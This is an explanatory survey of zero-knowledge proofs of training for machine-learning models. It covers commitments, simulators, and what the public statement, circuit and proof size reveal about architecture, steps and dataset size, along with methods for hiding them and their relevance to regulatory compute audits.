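# What zero-knowledge proofs of training hide and what they reveal

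## What a zero-knowledge proof of training states and what it promises to hide

A zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) is a cryptographic proof that a stated training procedure, run on a particular dataset, produced a particular machine-learning model. The party who checks the proof sees neither the model nor the data. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) defined zero-knowledge proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* as proofs that convey nothing beyond the correctness of what they prove. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) formulated the version for training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* and built one for logistic regression, a simple model that a bank might use to score loan applicants.

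Suppose a lender uses such a model, and a regulator wants to know whether the lender trained it on the customer records it registered, with the algorithm it described, and without adjusting the weights by hand afterwards. The lender could hand over everything and let the regulator retrain the model, but it won't want to, because the model is a trade secret and the records are confidential. Policharla (2024), one of the co-authors, describes this conflict in a plain-language summary of the work, and adds that auditors have typically been for-profit firms paid by the companies they audit. A zkPoT would let the regulator check the training without seeing the model or the records.

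### The parts of the proof

The lender is the *prover* and the regulator is the *verifier*. The *public statement* is everything the regulator holds besides the proof: the training algorithm, its settings, and short strings that stand in for the model and the records. The *witness* is what the lender keeps to itself: the records, the weights, the intermediate values of the computation and any secret randomness. The *Community Reference* from ZKProof (2022), a standardisation initiative, describes the link between statement and witness as a relation R, a set of permissible pairs (x, w), where x is the public statement and w is the witness. The lender claims to know a w for which (x, w) is in R.

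The short strings are *commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes. The lender feeds the customer records m and a fresh random string r into a public function and sends the regulator the result, c = Com(m; r). The commitment is *binding* if the lender cannot later open c as a different set of records, and *hiding* if c reveals nothing about the records. Garg and colleagues need both properties. Binding stops the lender from swapping the model or dataset partway through, and hiding keeps the commitments themselves from leaking information. Hiding requires r because without it, a regulator who suspected a particular dataset could commit to that dataset and compare the result with c.

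Proof systems of this kind do not check ordinary program code. They check a *circuit*, which is the computation written out as a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications, usually on integers modulo a large prime. Some inputs of the circuit are public and some belong to the witness, and the prover shows that the whole thing evaluates to 1, meaning "accept". For logistic regression the circuit has to cover many repetitions of one update,

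w_j = w_(j−1) − (a/B) · X_jᵀ (f(X_j w_(j−1)) − y_j),

where w is the vector of weights, X_j and y_j are a batch of B customers with their outcomes, a is the learning rate and f squeezes a score into a value between 0 and 1. The usual f involves an exponential, which is expensive to express in additions and multiplications. Garg and colleagues replace it with three straight segments (0, then x + 1/2, then 1) and store real numbers as integers with a fixed number of binary places. They note that such changes are standard in privacy-preserving machine learning and have little effect on accuracy. Still, the algorithm the regulator gets assurance about is this modified one, and the lender has to have trained with it.

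A circuit can check a finished model instead of repeating each training step, as long as it accepts exactly the models that the training would produce. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) does this for XGBoost, a method that builds a model out of many small decision trees and that finance firms use widely. The circuit takes the finished trees as input, passes every record through them, and checks that each split is the one with the largest gain. The paper proves that this check succeeds if and only if the training algorithm would have produced the same trees. On a standard dataset of about 30,000 credit-card customers, with 100 trees of depth five, the proof took about 22 minutes over a fast local network and required 61 gigabytes of communication. That is a lot of communication for a small dataset, but a lender could manage it for an annual audit.

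### The statement in symbols

Garg and colleagues start from a public learning algorithm C that takes data and randomness and returns a model:

model = C(data, rand).

The randomness covers choices such as how the algorithm divides the records into batches. A proof of training then consists of three algorithms:

- Commit(data, rand) outputs σ, a commitment to the data and the randomness.
- Prove(data, rand) outputs the model, a commitment σ′ to the model, and a proof π.
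- Verify(σ, σ′, π) outputs a bit b, which is 1 if the verifier accepts.

The lender runs Commit and Prove, keeps the model, and sends σ, σ′ and π. The regulator runs Verify on those three strings. *Correctness* requires that an honestly trained model always pass. *Soundness* requires that, once σ is fixed, no efficient cheating prover can get the verifier to accept a model different from C(data, rand), except with negligible probability. "Negligible" means that the probability eventually falls below 1/f(λ) for every polynomial f, where λ is the *security parameter*, a number that sets the strength of the cryptography.

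Soundness assumes that the trainer made σ honestly, which matters a good deal to a regulator. A lender who invents 30,000 customers, commits to them and trains on them as declared will pass, because the model really did come from the committed data. Garg and colleagues suggest having the source of the data sign it, so that the lender must also prove that it knows valid signatures. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which certifies how well a model generalises relative to a committed training set, excludes forged datasets from its threat model. A lender free to choose the training randomness could also retrain with many seeds and keep the model it liked best. Garg and colleagues therefore allow the verifier to generate the randomness instead.

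Melissaris and colleagues write the same kind of statement as a relation, with the public part on the left and the witness on the right:

((c_M, c_D), (M, D, r, ρ)), where c_M = Com(M; r), c_D = Com(D; ρ) and M = TrainXGB(D).

Here the prover must also keep secret the random strings r and ρ, which Garg and colleagues leave implicit in their notation. There is no separate training randomness because this version of XGBoost is deterministic. The soundness condition also requires a prover whose proof passes to know a dataset D and a model M that fit the two commitments.

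The statement has the same form for deep networks, but the computation needed to prove it changes. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) have the prover commit to the model after every iteration of gradient descent and attach a proof that covers all the training up to that point. For an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters and batches of 16, the prover needed 22 minutes per iteration. The proof stayed at 1.36 megabytes regardless of the number of iterations, and checking it took about a tenth of a second. A proof this short is called *succinct*, and it can also be zero-knowledge, but that has to be shown separately. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in the blockchain industry often apply the label "ZK" to proofs that are merely succinct.

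### What it means to learn nothing

Cryptographers define secrecy by comparing a verifier who receives the proof with someone who receives no proof. The proof added nothing if that person can produce whatever the verifier can. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains why a simpler definition, that the regulator learns nothing about the records, is hard to make exact. The regulator may already know a lot from a credit bureau or published default rates, and a definition should not count that knowledge as something the proof revealed.

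The device that makes the comparison work is the *simulator*. Call everything the verifier sees during the check the *transcript*. A simulator is an efficient algorithm that receives only the public statement x and produces an imitation transcript. The proof system is zero-knowledge if, for every x and every witness w that belongs with it,

Sim(x) ≈ Transcript(x, w),

where ≈ means that nobody can reliably tell the two sides apart. The witness appears on the right and not on the left.

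To see why this means the regulator learned nothing from the real transcript, suppose the regulator has a procedure for extracting some fact from real transcripts, such as whether a certain customer defaulted, and runs it on the simulator's output. If it succeeds just as often, the fact was already available from the public statement, because the simulator never had the customer records. If it succeeds less often, the procedure can distinguish real transcripts from imitations, which the definition rules out. The argument applies to any fact the regulator might seek, so it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

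Although anyone can produce a convincing transcript without the witness, a lender who never trained the model still can't reliably convince a verifier, as an example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows. In the example, x and y are two numbers with no common factor. The number y is a *residue* modulo x if some square leaves the same remainder as y on division by x, and a *nonresidue* otherwise. The prover can tell residues from nonresidues and wants to show that y is a nonresidue. The verifier secretly flips n coins. For each heads it sends a random square modulo x, and for each tails a random square multiplied by y. The prover then labels each number a residue or a nonresidue. If y is a nonresidue, the labels match the coins exactly. If y is a residue, heads and tails produce the same kind of number, so the prover can match all n coins only by luck, with probability 1 in 2ⁿ.

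The simulator flips the coins itself, computes the numbers from them, and writes down the coins as the prover's replies. The result has exactly the same distribution as a real transcript, but the simulator produces it without sorting anything. A real prover cannot do this because it does not see the verifier's coins before it answers. The verifier is convinced because it kept its coins secret during the exchange, so a written record of the exchange is not convincing by itself. In many modern proofs, the prover sends a single message and the verifier flips no coins, so the simulator needs a different advantage over a real prover. In ZKProof's definition, it generates the shared setup parameters itself and keeps a *trapdoor*, a secret about those parameters that a real prover does not have.

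Garg and colleagues write the condition in a more compact form:

Sim(1^λ) ≈ (σ, σ′, π).

The notation 1^λ means that the simulator receives only the security parameter, so it has to make up even the commitments. Hiding makes this possible, since a commitment to a string of zeros is indistinguishable from a commitment to customer records. (In Lindell's introductory example, the simulator similarly gives the adversary an encryption of zeros.) The simulator must also know which computation the imitation proof is about. Because C is public and fixed before the protocol runs, it can be built into the simulator. In the general form Sim(x), x contains this information.

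In the compact form, one simulator has to work for all data, and it is not given the size of the dataset. If the length of the proof varied with the number of customers, the simulator could not get the length right. The definition therefore works only if C already fixes the number of records, the number of training steps and anything else that shapes the transcript, which makes all of these public. Garg and colleagues write that the proof should reveal nothing about the model, but the formula also protects the records, because it must hold for every possible dataset and the simulator must also imitate the commitment to the data.

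The strength of the promise depends on what ≈ means. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a judge who must decide whether samples are real. Zero knowledge is *perfect* if the two distributions are equal, *statistical* if a judge with unlimited time but a limited number of samples can do essentially no better than guess, and *computational* if this holds only for judges whose time is also limited. With computational zero knowledge, a regulator who stored the transcript might learn something from it years later if someone broke the underlying cryptography. The promise also depends on whether the verifier follows the protocol. In the example above, a cheating verifier could send 42 in place of its first number and learn from the reply whether 42 is a residue, which it may have had no fast way to compute. That protocol is safe against an *honest* verifier but perhaps not against a *malicious* one.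 Goldreich, Sahai and Vadhan's *Honest-Verifier Statistical Zero-Knowledge Equals General Statistical Zero-Knowledge* shows how to convert any interactive proof that is statistical zero-knowledge against honest verifiers into one that is so against every verifier. Under the definition of Garg and colleagues, the regulator sends no messages during the proof, so it cannot cheat in this way.

### A guarantee relative to the public statement

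The simulator receives the public statement as input, so zero knowledge limits only what the regulator can learn from the proof beyond that statement. The regulator may still learn anything it can read in the statement or calculate from it.

A statement can reveal information that it doesn't explicitly contain. Melissaris and colleagues have the prover commit to the trees and, separately, to a number called the base score, z₀ = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of training records with a positive label. For a lender, that is the share of customers who defaulted. Suppose the lender thought this parameter was harmless and published z₀ = −1.27. The regulator could invert the formula and get p ≈ 0.22. The number of records is a public parameter of the protocol, so if there were 30,000, the regulator could also work out that about 6,600 customers had defaulted. The proof would still be zero-knowledge,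 because a simulator given the same z₀ could do the same calculation.

The same limit applies to proofs about a model's behaviour. *NanoZK* (2026) gives a simulator for proofs of inference, which show that a language model with committed weights produced the output y from the input x. The real prover commits to the values passing between the model's layers, and each commitment includes fresh uniform randomness, which makes it a uniformly random element of a mathematical group. The simulator draws random elements instead and calls an existing simulator for each layer's proof, so it never uses the weights. But its inputs are the weight commitment, x and y, so the theorem does not cover anything an observer could infer about the weights from the outputs over time. The public statement in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) contains even more information. It includes the declared architecture, the training objective,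 the text sequences used for evaluation, a commitment to the weights and a claimed value. An auditor who already has this information and accepts the proof learns that the committed weights satisfy the evaluation relation.

A lender that wants to know what a zkPoT will keep secret therefore has to go through the public statement item by item. Training settings usually appear in it, and so may an accuracy figure. The largest item that can move from the witness to the statement is the model itself. Garg and colleagues keep the model private by default, but remark that one can write an analogous definition with the model in the clear. The simulator would then receive the model as an input,

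Sim(1^λ, model) ≈ (σ, π),

and the proof would still hide everything about the customer records that the weights do not give away. What the weights do give away, the regulator could read off without any proof. Limiting that takes a change to the training itself, such as differential privacy, which bounds how much any one record can affect the distribution of what the lender releases.

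## What the verifier is told: architecture, steps, dataset size and hyperparameters

Published zkPoT systems generally keep the weights and training records secret and treat most other facts about the run as public. The public facts include the *architecture* (the arrangement and size of the network's layers) and the *hyperparameters* (settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and batch size). A regulator needs some of these facts for the proof to mean anything. Others are public only because hiding them would make the proof slower or harder to build.

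A verifier can find a fact such as the model's architecture or the dataset size in the public statement, in the circuit, or in measurable properties of the proof such as its length. To keep such a fact secret, a developer therefore has to do more than leave it out of the statement.

### Facts in the public statement

In Garg and colleagues' protocol, the verifier receives a specification of the training algorithm along with the proof and the commitments. The specification contains details such as the number of steps, the architecture, the learning rate and the batch size. Garg and colleagues also assume that everyone knows the starting weights w₀. None of this appears in the notation Verify(σ, σ′, π), because it is all part of the public algorithm C. A regulator therefore knows more about a lender's training process than the three strings the lender sends contain.

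*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar arrangement for deep networks. An AI company and a government agency agree beforehand on the network structure, the number of training steps, the learning rates and the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. In the threat model, the agency follows the protocol but is curious about the data and the model parameters, which the system is designed to hide.

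The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) discloses more. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset. The system uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a number called the rank. The public inputs are a hash of the starting weights, a commitment to the dataset, and a description of the training program. The description covers the loss function, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the ranks, the numerical precision, the budgets for epochs and batches, and the policy for random seeds. A manifest adds the data sources and their licences, hashes of the preprocessing code, and the location of the trainable layers.

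The trainer hashes the manifest, and the circuit takes the hash as a public input and checks its own constants against it. In their privacy analysis, Akgül and colleagues list only hashes, commitments, budgets and compliance with the policy as revealed. But a regulator who has only the hash learns that the training followed some fixed settings, not which ones, so someone has to reveal the manifest for the proof to be useful. A developer could reveal it to the regulator and publish only the hash, which would hide the settings from competitors unless they could guess them.

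For boosted trees, the public parameters in Melissaris and colleagues are the number of records, features and trees, the number of bins the algorithm sorts each feature into, the depth of the trees, the learning rate and two regularisation settings. XGBoost prunes a branch when no split improves the model, so the final shape of each tree depends on the customers in the dataset. To hide this shape, ZKBoost fills every tree to its full depth with dummy nodes that send all records to the right. With a depth of five, the regulator knows that each tree has room for 32 leaves but not how many are real.

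Publishing the pruned shape is riskier for the people in the data than publishing the depth limit, because the shape is a result of training, while the developer chose the limit. A chosen setting can still depend on the data. If a lender tried fifty learning rates on the same customers and kept the best one, that rate depends on those customers, though one number can reveal very little about any of them.

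### Facts built into the circuit

A verifier has to know that the prover satisfied the right circuit. In many succinct proof systems, a setup step compiles the circuit into a *verification key*, a short string that the verifier uses in place of the circuit. The key looks like random data, so a regulator can't tell from the key alone which circuit it came from. The usual remedy is to give the regulator the circuit so that it can compile the key itself and compare the two. This reveals every constant and dimension in the circuit to the regulator.

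The architecture is hard to keep out of the circuit because the layout of one follows the layout of the other. Sun and colleagues prove a network's arithmetic with the *sumcheck protocol*, in which a prover shows that a long sum is correct by answering a short series of random challenges. To check a matrix product Z = XY, the verifier picks random points u and v, and the prover shows that

Z̃(u, v) = Σᵢ X̃(u, i) · Ỹ(i, v).

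X̃, Ỹ and Z̃ are polynomials that reproduce the entries of the matrices, and the sum runs over the columns of X. The point u contains one random number for each binary digit of a row index, so a matrix with 1,024 rows needs 10 numbers and one with 2,048 rows needs 11. The verifier must therefore know the dimensions, at least rounded up to the next power of two, to issue the challenge. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the lack of a short commitment to a complete network, which leaves "verification dependent on architecture knowledge".

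Other quantities determine the size of the circuit. If the circuit repeats every update, it contains one copy of the update per step. The batch size sets the number of rows in each copy, and the dataset size sets the number of inputs. Kaizen, the system from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, instead proves each iteration separately and combines the proofs *recursively*, so that each new proof also shows that the earlier ones are valid. The circuit therefore doesn't fix the step count, and the developer can decide during training when to stop.

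The learning rate is different, because it is a single number and could simply be one more secret input. ZKBoost shows why designers still tend to make it public. In its proof system, adding committed values or scaling them by a known constant is free, while multiplying two secret values requires a proof. Each tree updates a customer's score by

z_k = z_(k−1) − η · w,

where w is the secret weight of the leaf that the customer reached and η is the learning rate. With a public η this step costs nothing except rounding. With a secret η, the prover could multiply each leaf weight by η once, which comes to 3,200 extra multiplications for 100 trees with 32 leaves each. That is a small expense, so here the learning rate is public mainly for convenience.

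Hiding the number format would require more work from the prover. After a fixed-point multiplication, the prover has to drop the surplus binary places. If the number of places f is public, this is a division by the known constant 2^f, which Melissaris and colleagues treat as an easy special case. Division by a secret number needs additional checks on the size of the quotient and the remainder, and training would require these checks after nearly every multiplication.

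### Facts that the size, timing and number of proofs reveal

The length of a proof may depend on facts that appear in neither the statement nor the circuit description. In the protocol of Garg and colleagues, the length grows linearly with the number of records and doesn't depend on the number of features. For 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, all phases together took less than 350 megabytes. The phase that depends on both the data and the model took 196 megabytes, or about 750 bytes per record. Someone who knew this rate and received 98 megabytes for the same phase would guess that the dataset had about 131,000 records.

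zkDL gives a blurrier signal. The prover stacks similar operations from all layers and all training steps and proves them together. Stacking N operations adds about log N to the proof, and the commitments grow with the square root of the amount of data they cover. Training for four times as many steps thus adds about two rounds of sumcheck and roughly doubles the size of the commitments. An observer who knew the architecture could estimate the step count to within a factor of about two from the number of rounds.

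At the other extreme, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) describes a protocol for a bank that suspects a fintech company of training on the bank's customer records. The company produces a separate proof for every gradient step, each up to about 80 kilobytes in the tested configurations, and publishes a separate commitment to each training record. The verifier can count the proofs and commitments to learn the exact number of steps and the exact size of the dataset.

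Akgül and colleagues commit to the dataset with a *Merkle tree*, a binary tree of hashes with one leaf per record. To prove that a record is in the dataset, the trainer supplies one hash for each level of the tree. If the trainer supplies 20 hashes, the verifier can infer that a balanced tree has between 524,289 and 1,048,576 leaves. In the mode where the verifier recomputes the batches from a shared random seed, it needs the exact number of records anyway to turn random numbers into valid positions in the dataset.

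The length of Kaizen's proof doesn't depend on the number of iterations, so the verifier can't infer the step count from it. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) achieves the same for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and keep a memory of earlier elements. Its prover folds the proofs for all steps into a single 165-kilobyte proof that takes 20 milliseconds to check.

A constant proof size does not make the step count secret, because the statement being proved may still include the count. Both systems are forms of incrementally verifiable computation, in which the verifier usually receives the number of steps as an input, along with the starting and final states. The developer can also disclose the count by forwarding the commitment and proof from every Kaizen iteration instead of only the last pair.

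The verifier can also estimate an upper limit on the number of iterations from the time between the data commitment and the proof. If a developer committed to its data on the first of the month and delivered the proof 30 days later, Kaizen's 22 minutes per iteration would allow at most about 1,960 iterations. SUMMER took 70.1 seconds per iteration for a network with 12 million parameters, which would allow about 37,000. These limits are weak because the developer can buy faster machines or wait before sending a finished proof.

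ZKBoost's running time grows in proportion to the number of trees but barely depends on the number of records. A dataset of 569 breast-cancer cases required 52 gigabytes of communication, not much less than the 61 gigabytes for the credit-card dataset, which had 53 times as many records. The number of records is one of the protocol's public parameters, so the regulator knows how many customers there are without having to estimate it from the traffic, which would be difficult.

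| System and model type | Facts that prover and verifier share | Effect of the run on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues: logistic regression | Steps, architecture, learning rate, batch size, starting weights | Length grows linearly with records |
| Sun and colleagues: deep networks | Network structure, steps, optimiser, learning rates | Length grows slowly with layers and steps |
| Kaizen: deep networks | Mini-batch gradient descent, with no iteration count fixed in advance | 1.36 MB for any number of iterations |
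| Li and Fan: recurrent networks | A prescribed training algorithm in quantised arithmetic | 165 KB for any number of iterations |
| Melissaris and colleagues: boosted trees | Records, features, trees, bins, depth, learning rate, regularisation | Time grows linearly with trees and barely with records |
| Akgül and colleagues: LoRA fine-tuning | Hash of starting weights, loss, optimiser, schedule, ranks, precision, budgets, seed policy | Final proof of about 4 to 6 MB |

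### Which facts the claim depends on

Suppose a lender proved only that its model came from gradient descent on the committed records, and kept the starting weights and learning rate secret. It could choose any starting weights w₀ by hand and set the learning rate to zero. Every update would leave the weights unchanged, and the proof would pass. The statement would be true of every possible model, so the regulator would learn nothing from the proof. The same would happen if the lender could set the number of steps to zero.

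The regulator therefore needs some constraint on these quantities, but not their exact values. The lender could keep the learning rate secret and prove that it lies in an agreed range. The starting weights need closer attention, because they can contain the results of earlier training. A lender could train a model on records it had no right to use, take the resulting weights as w₀, and then run a few hundred honest steps on approved data. Garg and colleagues make w₀ public, which lets the regulator check that it is a vector of zeros or the output of a known random generator. In fine-tuning, the regulator can instead check that the hash of the starting weights matches that of a model it recognises. A hash of unfamiliar weights shows only that the lender didn't change them later.

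An optimiser can have a starting point of its own. AdamW, which Akgül and colleagues use, keeps a running average of past gradients,

m_(t+1) = β₁ · m_t + (1 − β₁) · g_t,

where g_t is the current gradient and β₁ is a constant close to 1. It moves the weights in the direction opposite to this average, after scaling it by a similar average of squared gradients. If the statement named AdamW but left m₀ open, the developer could pick a large m₀ and push the weights wherever it liked during the first steps. The statement has to fix the initial state of the optimiser as well as its name and constants.

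The number of steps and the batch size limit how much of the data training can use. A lender that committed to a dataset of 30,000 customers and ran 10 steps with batches of 256 would have trained on at most 2,560 of them. It could truthfully say that the model came from the committed dataset, even though more than nine tenths of the customers had no influence on it. If the regulator cares whether the model reflects the whole customer base, it needs both numbers or a proof that every record appeared in some batch.

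The regulator may not need to know how many customers the dataset covers if someone other than the lender, such as a credit bureau, vouched for the data by signing the commitment. When the lender made the commitment alone, the regulator can easily compare the count with the number of customers on the lender's books. The usual reason for disclosing the count, however, is that the circuit has a fixed number of inputs.

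The regulator needs to know the architecture to verify that the lender used the type of model it registered, or to estimate how much computation the run required. It could accept any architecture if it only wanted to verify that no record outside an approved list entered the training.

The number format can change the claim considerably. Melissaris and colleagues, like Garg and colleagues, replace the sigmoid, the function that turns a score into a probability, with straight segments, but the two groups use different segments. For a score of 0.5, the segments of Garg and colleagues give 1 and those of Melissaris and colleagues give 0.625, while the exact function gives about 0.622. If the statement specified only "sigmoid", it would be unclear which model the training should have produced.

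The circuit works modulo a large prime, so a value that grows too large wraps around and can turn from positive to negative. Garg and colleagues require a prime of at least 2^(M+m+κ), where m is the number of binary places, κ is a security parameter, and M limits the size of every number in training. Melissaris and colleagues point out that a cheating prover could exploit wrap-around to reverse a comparison and pass off an inferior split as the best one. The verifier has to know the permitted ranges to rule this out.

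Rounding also lets the prover deviate slightly from the prescribed update. Akgül and colleagues accept an update if each coordinate falls within a tolerance τ of the prescribed value, where τ covers rounding and the approximation of functions such as softmax. If τ were 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024, a developer could add that much to a chosen weight at every step. Over 4,096 steps the additions could total 1, a large change for a typical network weight. A later gradient step might undo some of it, but a regulator would still want to know τ and the number of steps before relying on the proof.

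Training in ordinary floating-point arithmetic would still require this disclosure. Floating-point results can vary with the hardware and the compiler, and Melissaris and colleagues chose fixed-point numbers partly because floating-point training does not define a single computation to check. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that a fixed-point proof verifies a different computation from the one the GPUs performed. They propose checking the GPU arithmetic directly, which requires the developer to fix the order of operations in advance. Doing so slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 percent in the configuration they describe.

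### Working out passes and compute

Public facts can be combined. Suppose a statement gives 100,000 steps, a batch size of 256 and a dataset of 5.12 million records. The number of passes over the data is

100,000 × 256 / 5,120,000 = 5.

If the verifier knew only that the dataset size was between two consecutive powers of two, 4,194,304 and 8,388,608, it could still work out that the answer is between about 3 and 6.

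If the developer shuffles the dataset and works through all of it before starting again, each record appears exactly five times. If it instead draws each batch at random from the whole dataset, each record appears five times only on average. The chance that a given record never appears is then about e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent, so training misses roughly 34,500 records. A regulator who wants to know whether training used all the data therefore also needs to know the sampling rule.

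For a language model, the same facts lead to an estimate of the total computation. With 1,024 text sequences per batch and 4,096 tokens per sequence, each step processes about 4.2 million *tokens*, the word fragments that such models read. About 477,000 steps then amount to 2 trillion tokens. The architecture gives the number of parameters. A common rule of thumb says that training takes

6 × parameters × tokens

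arithmetic operations. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and computing the gradients costs about twice as much again. For 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the estimate is

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²².

The rule ignores some of the work in attention layers and assumes that every parameter is active for every token. That assumption fails for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, so their total parameter count is not enough to estimate the computation. Kimi K2, for example, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses around 32 billion per token, so applying the rule to the total would overstate the computation about thirtyfold.

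Regulators can use this estimate directly. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order used 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. Both relied on developers to report their own figures, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out. The 7-billion-parameter model in the example would use less than 1 percent of the European threshold, so even a large error in the rule of thumb wouldn't put it over. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, nearly four times that threshold.

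A proved step count would be better evidence than a declaration, but it covers only the run in the statement, not abandoned runs or any training already contained in the starting weights. A developer could split a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in half, start the second half from the weights produced by the first, and present a proof of only the second half, 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The regulator would have to trace the starting weights back to a random initialisation and add up the runs along the way.

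A competitor can do the same calculations. Any two of computation, parameters and tokens give the third. Applying the rule to the published computation figure for Llama 3.1 405B gives about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Estimates of the cost of such a run range from $60 million to $120 million, so at the same price per operation the 7-billion-parameter model would have cost roughly $130,000 to $270,000. The competitor also learns that its rival used nearly 290 training tokens per parameter. If the proof covers five passes over the same records, the competitor may suspect that the rival was short of fresh data.

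For many developers, revealing the training recipe is probably the greater loss. A competitor with its own data could use the facts that the parties share in zkDL to copy the network structure, optimiser and learning rates without paying for the experiments that led to them. The same facts would also help someone train imitation models for a membership inference attack. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the loss of architecture confidentiality as a recognised drawback of existing zero-knowledge approaches, and propose keeping the training specification private.

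How much confidentiality a developer loses depends on who must receive the statement. ZKBoost is interactive and convinces only the verifier who takes part, so a lender could disclose its settings to the regulator under a confidentiality agreement. A proof that anyone can check offers less protection, because everyone who checks it also needs the statement.

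## Keeping the architecture, step count or dataset size secret

Designers of proof systems often assume that the architecture, step count and dataset size will be public. *TeleSparse* (2025), for example, follows earlier work in assuming that the verifier knows the architecture and only the weights are private. Cryptography doesn't require these disclosures. A developer can hide all three, usually by producing a larger proof or by proving a slightly different statement.

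### Padding to a public maximum

The simplest way to hide the size of a training run is to build the circuit for the largest run anyone is likely to need and fill the unused part with dummies, as ZKBoost does with its trees. The verifier then learns only the maximum size.

Suppose a lender has 30,000 customers and uses the logistic-regression protocol of Garg and colleagues, in which one phase takes about 750 bytes per record. Without padding, that phase would take 22.5 megabytes. If the lender padded the dataset to 100,000 records, it would take 75 megabytes, and the regulator would learn only that the lender has at most 100,000 customers. Padding to the next power of two, 32,768, would increase the original 22.5 megabytes by only 9 percent, but a regulator who knew the padding rule could work out that the lender has more than 16,384 customers.

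The dummy records must not affect the model. In logistic regression, a record whose features are all zero adds nothing to the gradient, because the gradient multiplies each record's error by its features. But the update also divides by the number of records in the batch, so if 70 percent of them were dummies, the step would be 70 percent too short. The circuit therefore has to divide by the number of real records, which takes extra checks because that number is secret.

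The lender can hide the number of steps with a secret switch s_j, which is 1 for a real step and 0 for a dummy:

w_j = w_(j−1) − s_j · u_j,

where u_j is the update that the training algorithm prescribes. The circuit has to check that every switch is 0 or 1 and that no step comes after a dummy unless it is a dummy too. Otherwise the lender could turn off the update for any batch that moved the model in a direction it disliked. The circuit should also require a minimum number of real steps, since a run of zero steps would prove nothing.

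Padding an architecture takes more computation. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights. Padding both sides to 4,096 units gives it nearly 17 million, and the prover has to process all of them at every step.

Padding a dataset commitment can take much less computation. Akgül and colleagues use a Merkle tree, and their system has a private sampling mode that hides which records each batch contains. A trainer could fix the depth of the tree at 30 levels and leave most of it empty. All empty branches of the same height have the same hash, so the trainer wouldn't need to build a billion leaves. Each proof that a record is in the dataset would then contain 30 hashes, whatever the number of records. The true number of records, N, would become a secret input, since the training needs it to draw records at random. If records fill the tree from left to right, the trainer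 can prove N by showing that position N is occupied and the next one is empty. Without this check, the trainer could understate N and never train on the later records.

### Recursive proofs

With padding, the prover does the work of the longest permitted run even if its own run was short. Recursion avoids this extra work. Kaizen's proof has the same length for any number of iterations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of proof costs, describes folding the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for a whole run.

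The step count may still be an input to the final check. To remove it, the developer can wrap the result in one more proof, showing that it knows a number T between, say, 1,000 and 1,000,000 and a valid proof that T steps lead from the starting weights to the committed model. T is then part of the private witness. The developer has to prove only the steps it ran and generate the wrapper proof.

Recursion can also make the proof's length independent of model size. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) achieves this for a version of the language model DeepSeek. A constant length alone does not hide the architecture, because the verifier still has to know which circuit the proof is about.

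### Making the architecture a secret input

To hide the architecture, the developer has to move it from the circuit to the witness. This can be done with a *universal circuit*, which takes a description of another circuit and that circuit's inputs, and computes that circuit's output. The verifier knows only the universal circuit and the largest size of circuit it can simulate. Simulating a circuit of n gates takes on the order of n log n gates, so the overhead grows with the size of the computation.

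A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM) applies the same idea to software. Its circuit models a simple processor, and the program is data in the processor's memory. This design is flexible but slow for neural networks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such a processor needs about 1,000 cycles to emulate one floating-point multiplication and addition, and the prover must prove every cycle. A dedicated circuit for the same operation needs about 90 constraints.

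Researchers have therefore built faster systems that can hide only neural networks. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) deals with convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. Ordinary proofs for these networks reveal the number and order of the layers, the filter sizes, how far the filters move at a time, and any shortcuts between layers. These proofs often describe the computation as a list of equations, each stating that the product of two weighted sums equals a third. The coefficients of the sums encode the architecture and are normally public.

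Guo and colleagues let the prover commit to the architecture instead. The prover must also show that the committed architecture is valid, because otherwise it could commit to equations that leave the output undetermined and then prove any output it liked. On VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, with 64 inputs handled together, proving with a hidden architecture was only 30 percent slower than in the fastest comparable system. Allen and colleagues warn that hiding an architecture usually adds constraints and leaves fewer chances to optimise for a particular network. The VGG16 result suggests that the slowdown can be small, at least for a family of networks whose building blocks the designers know in advance.

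### Hiding a graph of matrix operations

*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of networks. It represents a network as a graph whose nodes are matrix operations, such as multiplying two matrices or applying a sigmoid to every entry. The prover starts with a claim about the network's output and works backwards. At each node, it replaces the claim about the result with claims about the matrices used to compute it, until only claims about the network's input and the committed weights remain.

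A verifier who followed this chain would see every operation and could reconstruct the whole graph, so the prover keeps the chain secret. It sends a second proof, which Cong and colleagues call a "proof of proof", to show that it knows a valid chain. The verifier sees commitments to the graph and to the weights, and one short proof.

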